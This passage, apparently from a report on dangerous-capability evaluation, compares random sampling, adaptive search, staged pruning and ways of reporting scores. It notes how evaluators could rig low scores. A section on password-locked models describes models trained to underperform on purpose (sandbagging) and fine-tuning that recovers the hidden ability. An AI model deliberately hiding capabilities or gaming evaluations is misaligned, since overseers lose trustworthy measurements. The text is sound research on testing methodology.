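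None of these comparisons with random sampling involves a dangerous capability. Wei and colleagues did study one, but they compared ways of improving an agent, not a search with a random sample of configurations. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, on tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. In each task, the agent must find a hidden piece of text called a flag, so it gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded.

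They tried five kinds of improvement:

- more attempts at each task;
- more steps within each attempt;
- prompt refinement, in which the model reads its last failed attempt and adds advice to the prompt before trying again;
- fine-tuning on the agent's own successes (33 of them) on separate practice tasks;
- an ADAS-style search for better scaffolds.

Eight hours on one H100 processor, costing less than $36, raised the agent's success rate by more than 40%, from a baseline of 0.58 to above 0.81. Prompt refinement worked best, solving more tasks than the same number of attempts with an unchanged prompt. The scaffold search also found improvements, but its scores varied widely between rounds, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the weak signal guiding the search.

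Part of the 40% comes from a difference in scoring, because the baseline is the success rate of a single attempt, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That comparison is fair when an attacker can retry freely, as when breaking a password on a copied file, but not for a login page that locks after a few failures, where the gains were smaller. The test set also had only 36 tasks. The result still supports the main argument for searching, since a few dollars of simple refinement revealed ability that didn't show up with a single prompt.

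### How adaptive choices weaken the evidence

An unlucky score in a random sample affects only one row of the results, but in a search it also affects what the evaluator runs next. Suppose one configuration truly succeeds 60% of the time and another 45%, and the search gives each 20 runs. The weaker one will come out ahead about one time in eight. The surrogate would then lower its predictions for configurations similar to the stronger one, and the search would move elsewhere. A search with a high κ may return to them later, but one with a low κ may never return. With 500 runs each, this mistake would almost never happen, but the same budget would cover far fewer configurations.

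The tested configurations also stop being representative of the list. If a search finds early that one scaffold does well, 40 of its 60 configurations may use it. The average score of the 60 would then be a poor guide to the other four scaffolds, and the number scoring above a safety threshold couldn't be used to estimate how many on the whole list would. The weights that correct an uneven random sample don't solve this, because they require every configuration to have a known, non-zero chance of selection, and rules such as expected improvement always pick the configuration they rank highest.

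A search over a fixed list can meet the first of the four conditions, because the evaluator can publish the list in advance, and the third, because they can report every run. It breaks the second by design, because earlier results determine what runs next. Registering the acquisition rule, its settings and the random seed would at least prevent the evaluator from choosing the runs themselves. An outsider with all the scores could then recompute every choice, which would partly meet the fourth condition, but they still couldn't tell whether the evaluator had run other searches and discarded them.

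When a language model writes the candidates, the first condition fails too. The evaluator can fix only that model, its instructions, the starting prompt and the budget. Repeating the search may produce different candidates, so outsiders depend on a record of the original search. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows prompt optimization by language models, but asks evaluators to document what they changed at each step, why, and how it affected the results.

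### Weak searches and low scores

A low result may only mean that the search was short or badly set up. Because a search is meant to find a high score, people can mistake such a result for good evidence that the model lacks a capability.

GEPA, an established prompt optimizer, for example, screens new prompts on a few questions and tests the survivors on more. Its first test can take several hundred calls. When Liu, Wang and colleagues limited it to 250 calls, it returned the starting prompt unchanged in 90 of 105 searches. On HotpotQA with Gemma-4-31B, this happened in all three searches, and the average score was 54.3%. With the same budget, BudgetAPO reached 74.3%.

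A developer who wanted a score below some threshold, such as 60%, could preregister a test with GEPA, a plain starting prompt and a limit of 250 calls, then follow the plan exactly and report every run. The developer could truthfully say that a leading optimizer had failed to improve the prompt. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, and an honest evaluator with little money could easily choose the same setup by mistake.

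Other settings can weaken a search less visibly. Snoek and colleagues found that Bayesian optimization's performance depended significantly on the choice of kernel, the formula for similarity. A low κ can keep the search close to a poor start. When Gideoni and colleagues included expert hints in ShinkaEvolve's instructions for a circle-packing problem, it matched the earlier published result in all three attempts, but without the hints it did so in only one of three. An evaluator could leave out such hints and describe the result as a fair test with neutral instructions.

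Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and steps until scores stop rising, and showing that scores have levelled off. This would expose a search that stopped too soon. But scores also stop rising when a search is stuck, and some of their agents kept repeating the same command when given more steps. Testing a random sample of configurations with the same resources is a useful second check. If the sample includes a higher score, the search was weak, but a search that beats the sample may still be far from the best score.

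High scores are easier to check than low ones. If a search finds a configuration that appears to solve 80% of the tasks, an outsider can run it 500 more times for $1,000 to see whether the score was luck. If the search finds nothing above 50%, the outsider has to look for a stronger configuration that the search may have missed.

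## The case for discarding weak configurations in stages

A random sample, a search and a fitted model each leave most of the 1,440 configurations untested. Staged pruning starts by testing all of them briefly. The evaluator drops the configurations that do worst, tests the rest more thoroughly, and repeats this until a few remain. If five runs are enough to recognise a hopeless configuration, the evaluator doesn't have to pay for the other 495.

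The idea of discarding weak configurations in stages comes from hyperparameter tuning. A model with bad settings often looks bad long before its training ends, so engineers can stop it early and use the computing time on better ones.

### Successive halving

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, brought to this problem an algorithm called successive halving, which Karnin and colleagues had proposed in 2013 for bandit problems. It works as follows:

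1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds. Each round halves the number of candidates, so 1,024 candidates take ten rounds.
2. Split the first round's share equally among all the candidates.
3. Rank the candidates by score and drop the worse half.
4. Split the next round's share among the survivors, who now get twice as much each, and continue until one is left.

With 1,024 candidates, the last two each get 512 times as much testing in the final round as they got in the first.

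Discarding weak configurations in stages saves runs because some comparisons are much easier than others. Two candidates are certain to be ranked correctly once each score is within half the gap between their final scores. A 20-point gap therefore allows an error of 10 points in each score, while a 2-point gap allows only 1. The error in a success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the narrower gap takes about a hundred times as many. An evaluator who splits runs evenly has to give every candidate enough for the hardest comparison, whereas successive halving concentrates them on the close rivals. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's tuning experiments, it typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than simpler methods.

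### Five rounds for 1,440 configurations

The evaluator can keep more or less than half of the configurations in each round. The example below keeps about a quarter and makes fresh runs every round.

| Round | Configurations | Runs each | Total runs | Cost at $2 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,440 | 5 | 7,200 | $14,400 |
| 2 | 360 | 20 | 7,200 | $14,400 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 7,200 | $14,400 |
| 4 | 22 | 320 | 7,040 | $14,080 |
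| 5 | 5 | 500 | 2,500 | $5,000 |
| All | | | 31,140 | $62,280 |

This is 4.3% of the full grid, and close to the $60,000 cost of fully testing 60 random configurations. Counting earlier runs towards later rounds would reduce the total to 24,180, but a configuration's lucky results from the first round would then still count in the later ones.

The first round is also useful by itself because it tests every configuration, though with very few runs each. Together, its 7,200 runs estimate the average score across the whole list of configurations to within about 1 point on the tasks tested. A search for the strongest configuration doesn't provide this average.

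The cost is this predictable only if every run has the same price. Under the uneven prices used earlier, a run costs $100 in the 48 configurations that combine the multi-agent scaffold with the long token budget. If those 48 are the strongest, they reach the third round and then fill every place in the fourth and fifth. Testing them would cost about $1.46 million, more than the full grid at the flat price. The evaluator needs to plan for this before starting, because otherwise the money may run out in the third round, and the finalists will be the strongest of the cheap configurations.

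### Losing the strongest configuration in the first round

Five runs per configuration is a very small sample. Suppose one configuration succeeds 60% of the time, the other 1,439 succeed 40% of the time, and all runs are independent. About 125 of the weaker configurations will succeed four or five times out of five, and about 332 will succeed exactly three times. The second round has 360 places, so every configuration with four or five successes advances, and those with three successes fill the remaining places, about 235.

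The strong configuration has a 32% chance of succeeding at most twice, which eliminates it. It has a 35% chance of succeeding exactly three times, and it then loses the tie-break about 29% of the time. Its total chance of elimination in the first round is therefore about 42%. If it reaches the second round, with 20 runs, it has about a one in eight chance of being eliminated there. Later rounds almost never eliminate it, so it reaches the final about half the time.

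A random sample of 60 of the 1,440 configurations includes the strongest one only 4.2% of the time. For about the same money, staged pruning is roughly twelve times as likely to test it fully. The odds improve further if the strongest configuration stands out more. If true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of the 1,440 typically scores about 0.72, and the chance that the first round eliminates it falls to about 24%.

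Rare successes are harder to detect. Suppose that one configuration breaks into a server in 10% of its runs and the other 1,439 never do. It has a 59% chance of failing all of its first five runs, which would leave it tied with all the others. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, it has a 44% chance of being eliminated, so a report of no successes would be weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

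Raising the first round to 20 runs per configuration would reduce the chance of eliminating the one that succeeds 60% of the time to about one in eight. But the round would then cost $57,600, nearly the whole budget.

Another option is to drop a configuration only when the evidence against it is clear. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called racing, which compares candidates on the same test problems and removes one when a paired statistical test shows that it is worse. This helps protect good configurations from being dropped through bad luck, but in the example it would remove no configurations after five runs. Even if one configuration solved all five tasks and another solved none, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The evaluator would have to keep running all 1,440 configurations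 until differences became clear, without knowing in advance how long that would take.

### Hyperband

An evaluator with a fixed budget can test many configurations briefly or a few thoroughly, and usually doesn't know which is better. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) calls this the "n versus B/n" problem, where n is the number of configurations and B the budget. It is better to start with many if scores settle quickly or most configurations are poor, and with few if scores settle slowly or the configurations are all about equally good.

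Hyperband avoids the choice by running successive halving several times from different starting points. Li and colleagues call each run a bracket. In their example, they tuned a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. No configuration could train for more than 81 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and they kept a third of the configurations after each round. The table shows the number of configurations in each round and how many epochs each configuration gets.

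| Bracket | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 for 1 epoch | 27 for 3 | 9 for 9 | 3 for 27 | 1 for 81 |
| B | 27 for 3 | 9 for 9 | 3 for 27 | 1 for 81 | |
| C | 9 for 9 | 3 for 27 | 1 for 81 | | |
| D | 6 for 27 | 2 for 81 | | | |
| E | 5 for 81 | | | | |

Hyperband draws new random configurations for every bracket and returns the best result overall. Bracket A prunes hardest, while bracket E is random search, in which every configuration gets the full 81 epochs. Over 70 trials, bracket B did best, and Hyperband came close to it without anyone having to know beforehand which bracket would do best. Running all five brackets takes about five times as much work as running one. Li and colleagues report that results are not very sensitive to the share of configurations kept at each stage, and suggest keeping a third or a quarter.

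In tests tuning a larger network on three sets of images, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. On two of the sets, it clearly beat the versions of Bayesian optimization tested, and repeating only its most aggressive bracket did even better. On the third, street-view house numbers, a Bayesian method that also stopped weak candidates early did better than Hyperband. These results all come from training small networks. Nobody seems to have measured how well Hyperband works on prompts and scaffolds, where differences between candidates may take longer to show.

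An evaluator can still use bracket E. If half of the $60,000 goes to 30 random configurations with 500 runs each, those 30 have about a 79% chance of including at least one of the 72 strongest, and no early round can eliminate that configuration. Their results also show whether the early rounds run with the other half of the budget are misleading. If random configurations that would have failed the first round often turn out to be strong, that is a reason to prune less.

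### When more runs don't help

The only source of error discussed so far is chance, and more runs reduce its effect. An evaluator can also reduce the resources needed for early rounds by shortening each run or choosing easier tasks, but the ranking may then be wrong however many runs are done.

Li and colleagues draw a similar distinction in machine learning. Testing a finished model on a random part of the test data gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of its final score, but testing a half-trained model may give a biased one, because some models improve late. Bischl and colleagues give an example in which successive halving drops a configuration after a quarter of the full budget, though it would have overtaken the survivor near the end. Jamieson and Talwalkar argue that because nobody knows how quickly a candidate's score will settle, no amount of early testing can rule out that a dropped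 candidate was the best.

The best evidence that this matters for capability elicitation comes from hacking tasks. AISI and Irregular, a security company, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the agent's older history so it could keep working that long. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and about 8% of the tasks were first solved between 10 and 50 million tokens.

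*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* analyses AISI results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the strongest recent models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

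A short test can pick the wrong configuration if scores rise steadily with each doubling of the token budget but at different rates. Suppose that with 2 million tokens, configuration A solves 30% of the tasks and configuration B solves 24%. A gains 2 points with each doubling and B gains 5. They are tied at 8 million tokens, and at 50 million B leads by 47% to 39%. If only one can stay, an evaluator who runs the early rounds at 2 million tokens will nearly always drop B, and extra runs at that budget make this more certain.

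These numbers are invented, and AISI compared models and budgets, not different scaffolds or prompts for one model. AISI also warns that it had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But in the galaxy experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, agents with the bare prompt were ahead of agents with loading instructions after five minutes and behind them after twenty. A first round limited to five minutes would have dropped the better prompt.

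Short runs cause a further problem when the token budget is one of the choices. The long budget appears in 240 of the 1,440 configurations. If the evaluator caps every first-round run at the short budget, those 240 become duplicates of other configurations, and their scores don't measure what the longer budget adds.

The choice of tasks can have the same effect. Suppose 8 of the 100 tasks are solvable only with a long budget, and every configuration attempts the same five randomly chosen tasks in the first round. There is a 65% chance that the five include none of the 8, in which case the long-budget configurations can't show their advantage in that round. Choosing hard tasks on purpose doesn't solve this, because nearly every configuration may fail all five, leaving the evaluator with almost no basis for ranking them.

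Some tests are much less sensitive to the budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raising the limit from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Scores on health questions barely improved beyond 16,000 tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar difference within computer security. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, success rose with spending, but on a test of defensive work, more expensive runs did not necessarily do better.

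That paper also calculates what finished runs would have scored under a lower spending limit, and an evaluator could use the same method to check whether short runs are a safe basis for discarding configurations. The evaluator could give 20 random configurations the full budget, calculate their scores at a tenth of it, and compare the two rankings. If the rankings differ a lot, the early rounds should save money by using fewer runs rather than shorter ones. The check isn't perfect, because an agent that knows it has a small budget may work differently from the start. AISI still lists predicting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones as an open question.

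### Dropping the fine-tuned variants

Fine-tuning is tempting to drop first because the evaluator pays for it before the first run. Three-quarters of the list, 1,080 configurations, use one of the three fine-tuned variants, so all three have to exist before the first round begins. At $50,000 each, the lower of the two prices estimated earlier, the three cost more than twice as much as all five rounds of testing combined. Pruning them later doesn't recover this money, so the evaluator can save it only by not making the variants at all, perhaps because the original model has done badly.

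But a bad result from the original model is weak evidence about what fine-tuning would reveal. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained small language models to do well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password.

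Fine-tuning often recovered most of the ability with surprisingly little data. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also improved performance on others. Results were worse when many of the examples were wrong, and adding more of them didn't help. When the researchers had only weak examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers) still recovered most of the ability, as long as the examples weren't too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable for abilities beyond those of the people who write the examples, which limits its use in testing the most advanced models.

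These are early results on models with about 7 billion parameters, and an ability researchers have hidden by training may be easier to recover than one hidden in some other way. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a newer paper on similar locked models, notes that writing the start of the model's answer for it, which takes no training, recovers part of the hidden ability.

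So an evaluator who skips fine-tuning because prompts and scaffolds produced low scores may skip it when it would matter most. If a few good examples are often enough, as the experiments suggest, a cheaper compromise would be to fine-tune one variant lightly and include it from the first round. The main expense would probably be the experts who write the examples. Light fine-tuning wouldn't show what a large training run could teach the model, and Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning doesn't measure the gains from tools and scaffolds either.

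Once the variants exist, it is safer to drop configurations one by one than to drop a whole variant after the first round. A variant's average rests on 1,800 runs and is accurate to within about 2 points, so luck is less of a problem than with a single configuration, but the average can hide large differences between scaffolds. For example, a variant trained to use certain tools may be useless in four scaffolds and excellent in the fifth. An additive screening design would hide this too.

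### Rules set beforehand and decisions made afterwards

In the five-round example, results determine which configurations get more runs, but the evaluator doesn't have to decide anything after testing begins. The plan can state the number of runs in each round, the number of configurations that advance, the token limits, the choice of tasks and the treatment of crashes. It also needs a rule for ties. In the first round of the 60% example, about 332 configurations tie for 235 places. An evaluator who breaks the ties by hand can remove almost a hundred configurations of their choice and still truthfully say that only the top quarter advanced. Publishing a random order for breaking ties before testing begins prevents this.

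Some other kinds of pruning should be allowed, even though a complete ban would be simpler, because some problems appear only when the runs start. A scaffold may send commands in a format that the model can't read, or a tool may have lost its connection. Continuing to test such a configuration wastes money, and its score of zero reflects a software fault rather than the model's ability.

Statisticians have the same problem with multiverse analysis. Liu and colleagues argue that theory alone can't always identify the reasonable analyses, because some turn out to fit the data badly. They leave open whether an analyst should define the whole set first and then prune the failures, or build it up gradually from models that pass the checks. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, say analysts should remove implausible combinations beforehand. They also recall the dispute over Ganslmeier and Vlandas's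 3.6 billion estimates. Those estimates became more stable after a critic filtered out most of the analyses she considered unjustified, so the choice of what to remove can change the conclusion.

In elicitation, evaluators can interpret "broken" to favor the result they want. Suppose the multi-agent scaffold crashes in 10% of its runs. An evaluator who wants a low score can call it broken and remove all 288 configurations that use it, perhaps including the strongest. One who wants a high score can keep the scaffold and exclude the crashed runs, which raises the score of a configuration with 50 successes and 10 crashes in 100 runs from 50% to 56%. In the first round, this choice can decide whether a configuration survives, since three successes, one failure and one crash give 60% if the crash counts as a failure and 75% if it is excluded. Either treatment can sound reasonable, and it is often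 unclear whether the scaffold is at fault or the model that wrote the command that crashed it.

Repairing a fault is usually better than dropping the configuration. AISI's elicitation protocol calls for researchers to run a pilot study, to detect and fix serious failures, and to report both positive and negative results. In its main experiments, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* limited each model call to 90 minutes and repeated every attempt that reached the limit, a rule that doesn't depend on the score. An evaluator could similarly define a configuration as broken if, say, more than a fifth of its runs end before the model has taken any action. Someone who hasn't seen the scores can then apply the definition to every configuration. If a fault comes up that the plan doesn't cover, the evaluator can still remove the configuration, but should publish its runs and the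 reason for removing it.

With such rules, staged pruning still meets two of the four conditions, because the evaluator can fix the list of configurations in advance and report every run, including the five runs of each configuration dropped in the first stage. It breaks the condition that results do not decide what to run, but less completely than a search does, because every configuration gets its first five runs regardless of the results.

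An outsider who has all the runs and the tie-breaking order can recompute each cut, which partly meets the remaining condition. But they can't tell whether the evaluator repeated the first round until it gave the result they wanted. In the 60% example, an evaluator who already suspects which configuration is strongest and wants it eliminated has a 42% chance of succeeding in one attempt and 80% within three. Each attempt costs $14,400, whereas drawing a new random sample costs nothing.

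## Which score to report after a partial search

After a partial search, the evaluator has many scores and must decide which to report. Advocates of full grids and random samples want the distribution of results, while advocates of search want the maximum. Their disagreement is partly about what the test is for, but each option also has its own statistical problems.

### The distribution or the maximum

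The argument for reporting the maximum is that one working setup is enough to make a model dangerous. If someone publishes a scaffold that works, attackers can copy it, and one configuration out of 1,440 could then account for most of the misuse. AISI takes this side, writing that identifying dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

But AISI gives a good reason to want the distribution. Malicious actors differ in their skill at applying elicitation techniques, in the expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in the computing power available for methods such as multi-agent scaffolds. A maximum score shows only what the most capable of them could achieve. Suppose two models both reach 70% in their best configuration, but one scores above 60% in 700 configurations and the other in only two. Almost anyone could make good use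 of the first model, but few people would find either of the second model's two good configurations.

If 5% of the configurations on the list score above some level, it doesn't follow that 5% of attackers would reach that level, because attackers don't choose scaffolds at random. A more useful report might give the best score at each level of resources, such as a plain prompt with a basic scaffold, then any scaffold with the original model, then everything including fine-tuning.

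The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to match the statistic to the purpose, using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. This is sensible but doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because someone assessing risk may need to know both how dangerous a model can be and how easily people could make it that dangerous.

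### Why the highest of many scores is too high

The configuration with the highest score in a set is usually a good one whose score was also raised by chance. Selection inflation, also called the winner's curse, is the amount by which the best of many noisy scores overstates that configuration's true score.

It is easiest to see when no configuration is better than any other. Suppose every configuration truly succeeds 40% of the time, and the evaluator scores each on 100 independent runs. The standard error of each score is

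√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the expected inflation as

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ,

where K is the number of configurations, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the Zs are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The expected maximum of 60 such draws is about 2.32, and of 1,440 draws about 3.34. The best of 60 configurations should therefore show about 51%, and the best of 1,440 about 56%, although all of them truly score 40%.

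More runs per configuration help, but slowly. Even with 500 each, the best of 60 configurations would score about 45% and the best of 1,440 about 47%. In the first round of the staged pruning example, where each configuration gets only five runs, about 15 of the 1,440 would have a perfect score.

The inflation is smaller when configurations really differ, because the winner's lead then depends less on luck. If true scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier examples, the winner among 60 configurations scores about 5 points too high after 100 runs each, and about 1 point too high after 500. Selection inflation is therefore serious in short tests of similar configurations, such as small variations on a prompt, but minor in long tests of very different ones.

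Reporting the whole distribution has the same problem, because noise spreads the scores out. If 72 of the 1,440 configurations have true scores above a safety threshold, about 100 would have measured scores above it in a grid with 100 runs per configuration.

These calculations assume that every run is independent, but evaluators normally give all configurations the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help one configuration beat another. Suppose half the variance of each score comes from the shared choice of tasks. The inflation is then multiplied by √0.5, so the best of 60 scores about 48% and the best of 1,440 about 52%. An easy set of tasks still makes the winner look stronger than it would on other tasks of the same kind.

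Sharing tasks also limits how much repeated runs can help. If a prompt happens to contain advice that suits three of the 100 tasks, it will keep that advantage however many times the evaluator repeats those tasks, but would lose it on new ones.

Choosing which score to publish can give a company an advantage in public chatbot rankings. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. In the paper's experiments on the site itself, submitting several variants gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

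*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* projects a much smaller gain from luck in the votes alone, about 10 points once a model has 3,464 votes. If a single language model with a single prompt replaced the human voters, the projected gain would be 41 points, because extra matches average out luck in the votes but not the quirks of one judge. Evaluators who use a language model to grade an agent's work have the same problem, because a configuration that happens to write in a style the grader scores higher will keep its advantage over any number of runs.

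### Testing the winner on new tasks

The standard remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of tasks and score it on a second, held-out set, which the evaluator uses only for the final score. If the configuration won on the first set only by luck, there is no reason to expect the same luck on the second.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended splitting the tasks three ways:

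- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers;
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts, settings and other choices;
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, for the final score only.

No item should be in more than one set, and evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set while tuning. The Network calls failing to separate tuning data from final data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of items in a set is usually what matters. Its guide doesn't cover tests of agents, but the Network says the same practices apply to many of them.

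With 100 tasks, an evaluator could use 3 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 25 for the final score. If every configuration has a true success rate of 40%, the winner may score 51% or more on the tuning tasks, but on average it will score 40% on the final 25. Only the winner has to attempt those 25, so five attempts at each cost $250 in the running example.

Reserving only some of the tasks for the final score makes that score less precise. For a configuration that truly succeeds 60% of the time, with one attempt per task, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points on 100 tasks and 9.8 on 25. The chance that it scores below 50% is about 15% on a final set of 25 tasks, compared with 2% on all 100. On a set of 36 hacking tasks, like the one Wei and colleagues used, the recommended split leaves only 7 to 11 tasks for the final score.

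Repeating the 25 tasks reduces only the noise from individual runs. With five attempts at each task, the standard error is about 4.4 points if all the tasks are equally hard. But if the configuration always solves some tasks and never solves the others, repeats add no information and the standard error stays at 9.8 points. In that case, only adding more tasks would reduce the error, and writing them for dangerous capabilities may require scarce experts.

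An evaluator can also easily misuse the small final set by testing the top five configurations on it and reporting the best result. If all five are equally good and their results are independent, this adds about 11 points of inflation, as much as the split removed. The evaluator should choose one configuration before anyone runs the final tasks.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies a correction that resamples the existing results. In its tests, the correction reduces the inflation, but nearly tied models remain hard to rank. An evaluator with too few tasks to hold any back could use a similar correction, but it can't show how a configuration would do on a kind of task missing from the data.

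Testing on held-out tasks doesn't correct for better configurations that the search missed. Suppose one of the 1,440 configurations truly succeeds 60% of the time and the rest 40%. A random sample of 60 will probably miss the strong one. The best of the 60 then scores about 51% by chance after 100 runs each, and a test on held-out tasks correctly lowers this to about 40%. The lower score is accurate for the chosen configuration, but it is 20 points below what the model can do, whereas the inflated score was only 9 points below. The held-out test removed the inflation from picking the highest score, which had partly offset the error from missing the strong configuration.

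This means an evaluator can't treat a careful held-out score as an upper limit on the model's ability. That still doesn't justify reporting the inflated score, because the inflation depends on the number of runs, not on how much the search missed. The evaluator also shouldn't describe the held-out score as the score of the best configuration tested, because noise in the tuning scores may have ranked a weaker one first.

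*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that in most cases of interest no estimator of the best option's true average is unbiased in every situation. It points out that an estimator that tends to be too low has an advantage for showing that a method beats a baseline, because a high result is then more convincing. For showing that a model stays below a safety threshold, an estimator that tends to be too high has the advantage, because the claim is more convincing if even that estimate is below the threshold. Reporting both the uncorrected maximum and the held-out score would let readers see how much the choice matters, without extra work.

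### The expected best score for a given amount of search

Instead of choosing between an average and a maximum, an evaluator can report how the best score rises with effort. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed this for hyperparameter tuning. Suppose a researcher has tried B random configurations. For each smaller number n, their formula estimates the best score that someone who tried only n random configurations should expect:

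expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ]

The scores run from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B. The term (i/B)ⁿ is the chance that n draws all come from the lowest i scores, so the bracket is the chance that the best of the n draws is the i-th score.

Take four configurations with scores of 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%. When n is 2, the brackets are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best score is

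(1 × 20 + 3 × 30 + 5 × 40 + 7 × 70) / 16 = 50%.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. The formula allows the same configuration to come up twice, as if someone who tried two setups might try the 20% one both times. Their correction averages over sets of different configurations:

expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × C(i−1, n−1) / C(B, n)

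Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Four configurations make six pairs, with best scores of 30, 40, 70, 40, 70 and 70. The average of these scores is 53.3%. The gap between the two formulas' results grows as n approaches B.

| Configurations tried | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 70.0% |

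Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted that their original formula was biased but showed that the corrected one varies more from sample to sample. When they compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 random configurations of each, the corrected formula led to the wrong choice more often, and they still recommend the original. However, a tendency to underestimate is a more serious fault when measuring a dangerous capability than when choosing a text classifier. The corrected formula therefore seems better for dangerous capabilities, provided the evaluator also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

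In the running example, if true scores have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected best true score is about 52% after 5 configurations, 59% after 20 and 63% after 60. Each configuration costs $1,000, so readers can compare the result of a $5,000 search with that of a $60,000 one. The curve starts at the average, which advocates of random samples want, and ends close to the maximum that advocates of search want. Readers who expect an attacker to try five configurations, or fifty, can look up the expected best score for that many.

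The curve also makes comparisons between models fairer. In one test by Dodge and colleagues, logistic regression, a simple classifier, had a higher expected score than a neural network up to about 10 random configurations, and the neural network did better after that. Reporting only the best score from 50 configurations would have shown only the neural network's advantage.

Reporting the best score expected from a given number of random tries is a good compromise, but that number is a poor measure of an attacker's skill. When Dodge and colleagues tuned a published question-answering model at random, they needed about 55 configurations, or 18 days on one processor, before the expected best score matched the published one. They suspect the model's developers reached that score through a mixture of intuition and extensive tuning. An expert's first few attempts at elicitation may similarly be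 worth dozens of random ones, so the expected best of five random tries could badly understate what an expert would achieve in five.

Selection inflates the curve too. If 60 configurations all truly score 40% and each gets 100 runs, the expected best score appears to climb from 40% to 51% as the search grows, even though no configuration is better than another. An evaluator could avoid this by ranking the configurations on the tuning tasks but putting their held-out scores into the formula. The curve would then show how well the chosen configuration does on new tasks after each amount of search. The evaluator would have to run all 60 configurations on the held-out tasks, which would cost $15,000 for 25 tasks with five attempts each.

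The last part of the curve is also unreliable. Tang and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals calculated by resampling the data, a common method, contained the true value only about 70% of the time when they estimated the best of 20 from 50 scores. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) developed confidence bands that contain the entire curve with the stated probability. They recommend plotting the median, which half of all searches would exceed, rather than the mean.

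Lourie and colleagues found that it takes about 6.25 × k random configurations to get an informative upper limit, with 80% confidence, on the first k steps of the curve. A sample of 60 therefore gives an informative limit for searches of up to nine or ten configurations, and a sample of 144 for searches of up to about 23. For larger searches, the data can't rule out a much higher score. Dodge and colleagues likewise make no claims about searches larger than the one the researcher ran.

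### Why the curve doesn't fit an adaptive search

Both formulas assume that every score is an independent draw from the same distribution, so that any n of the B scores could have been the first n. In an adaptive search, the order matters because earlier scores guide later choices. Suppose a search tries 10 configurations that average 35%, then uses their scores to choose 50 more that average 55%. The formulas treat all 60 alike and put the expected score after one try at about 52%, even though the early tries averaged 35%.

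An evaluator can still plot the best score found so far at each step, but the plot describes only that one search. Estimating what a typical search would find requires repeating the entire search with different random seeds. Snoek and colleagues could do this 100 times because they had already run the full grid and only had to look up the results. In the running example, each repeat of a 60-configuration search would cost another $60,000.

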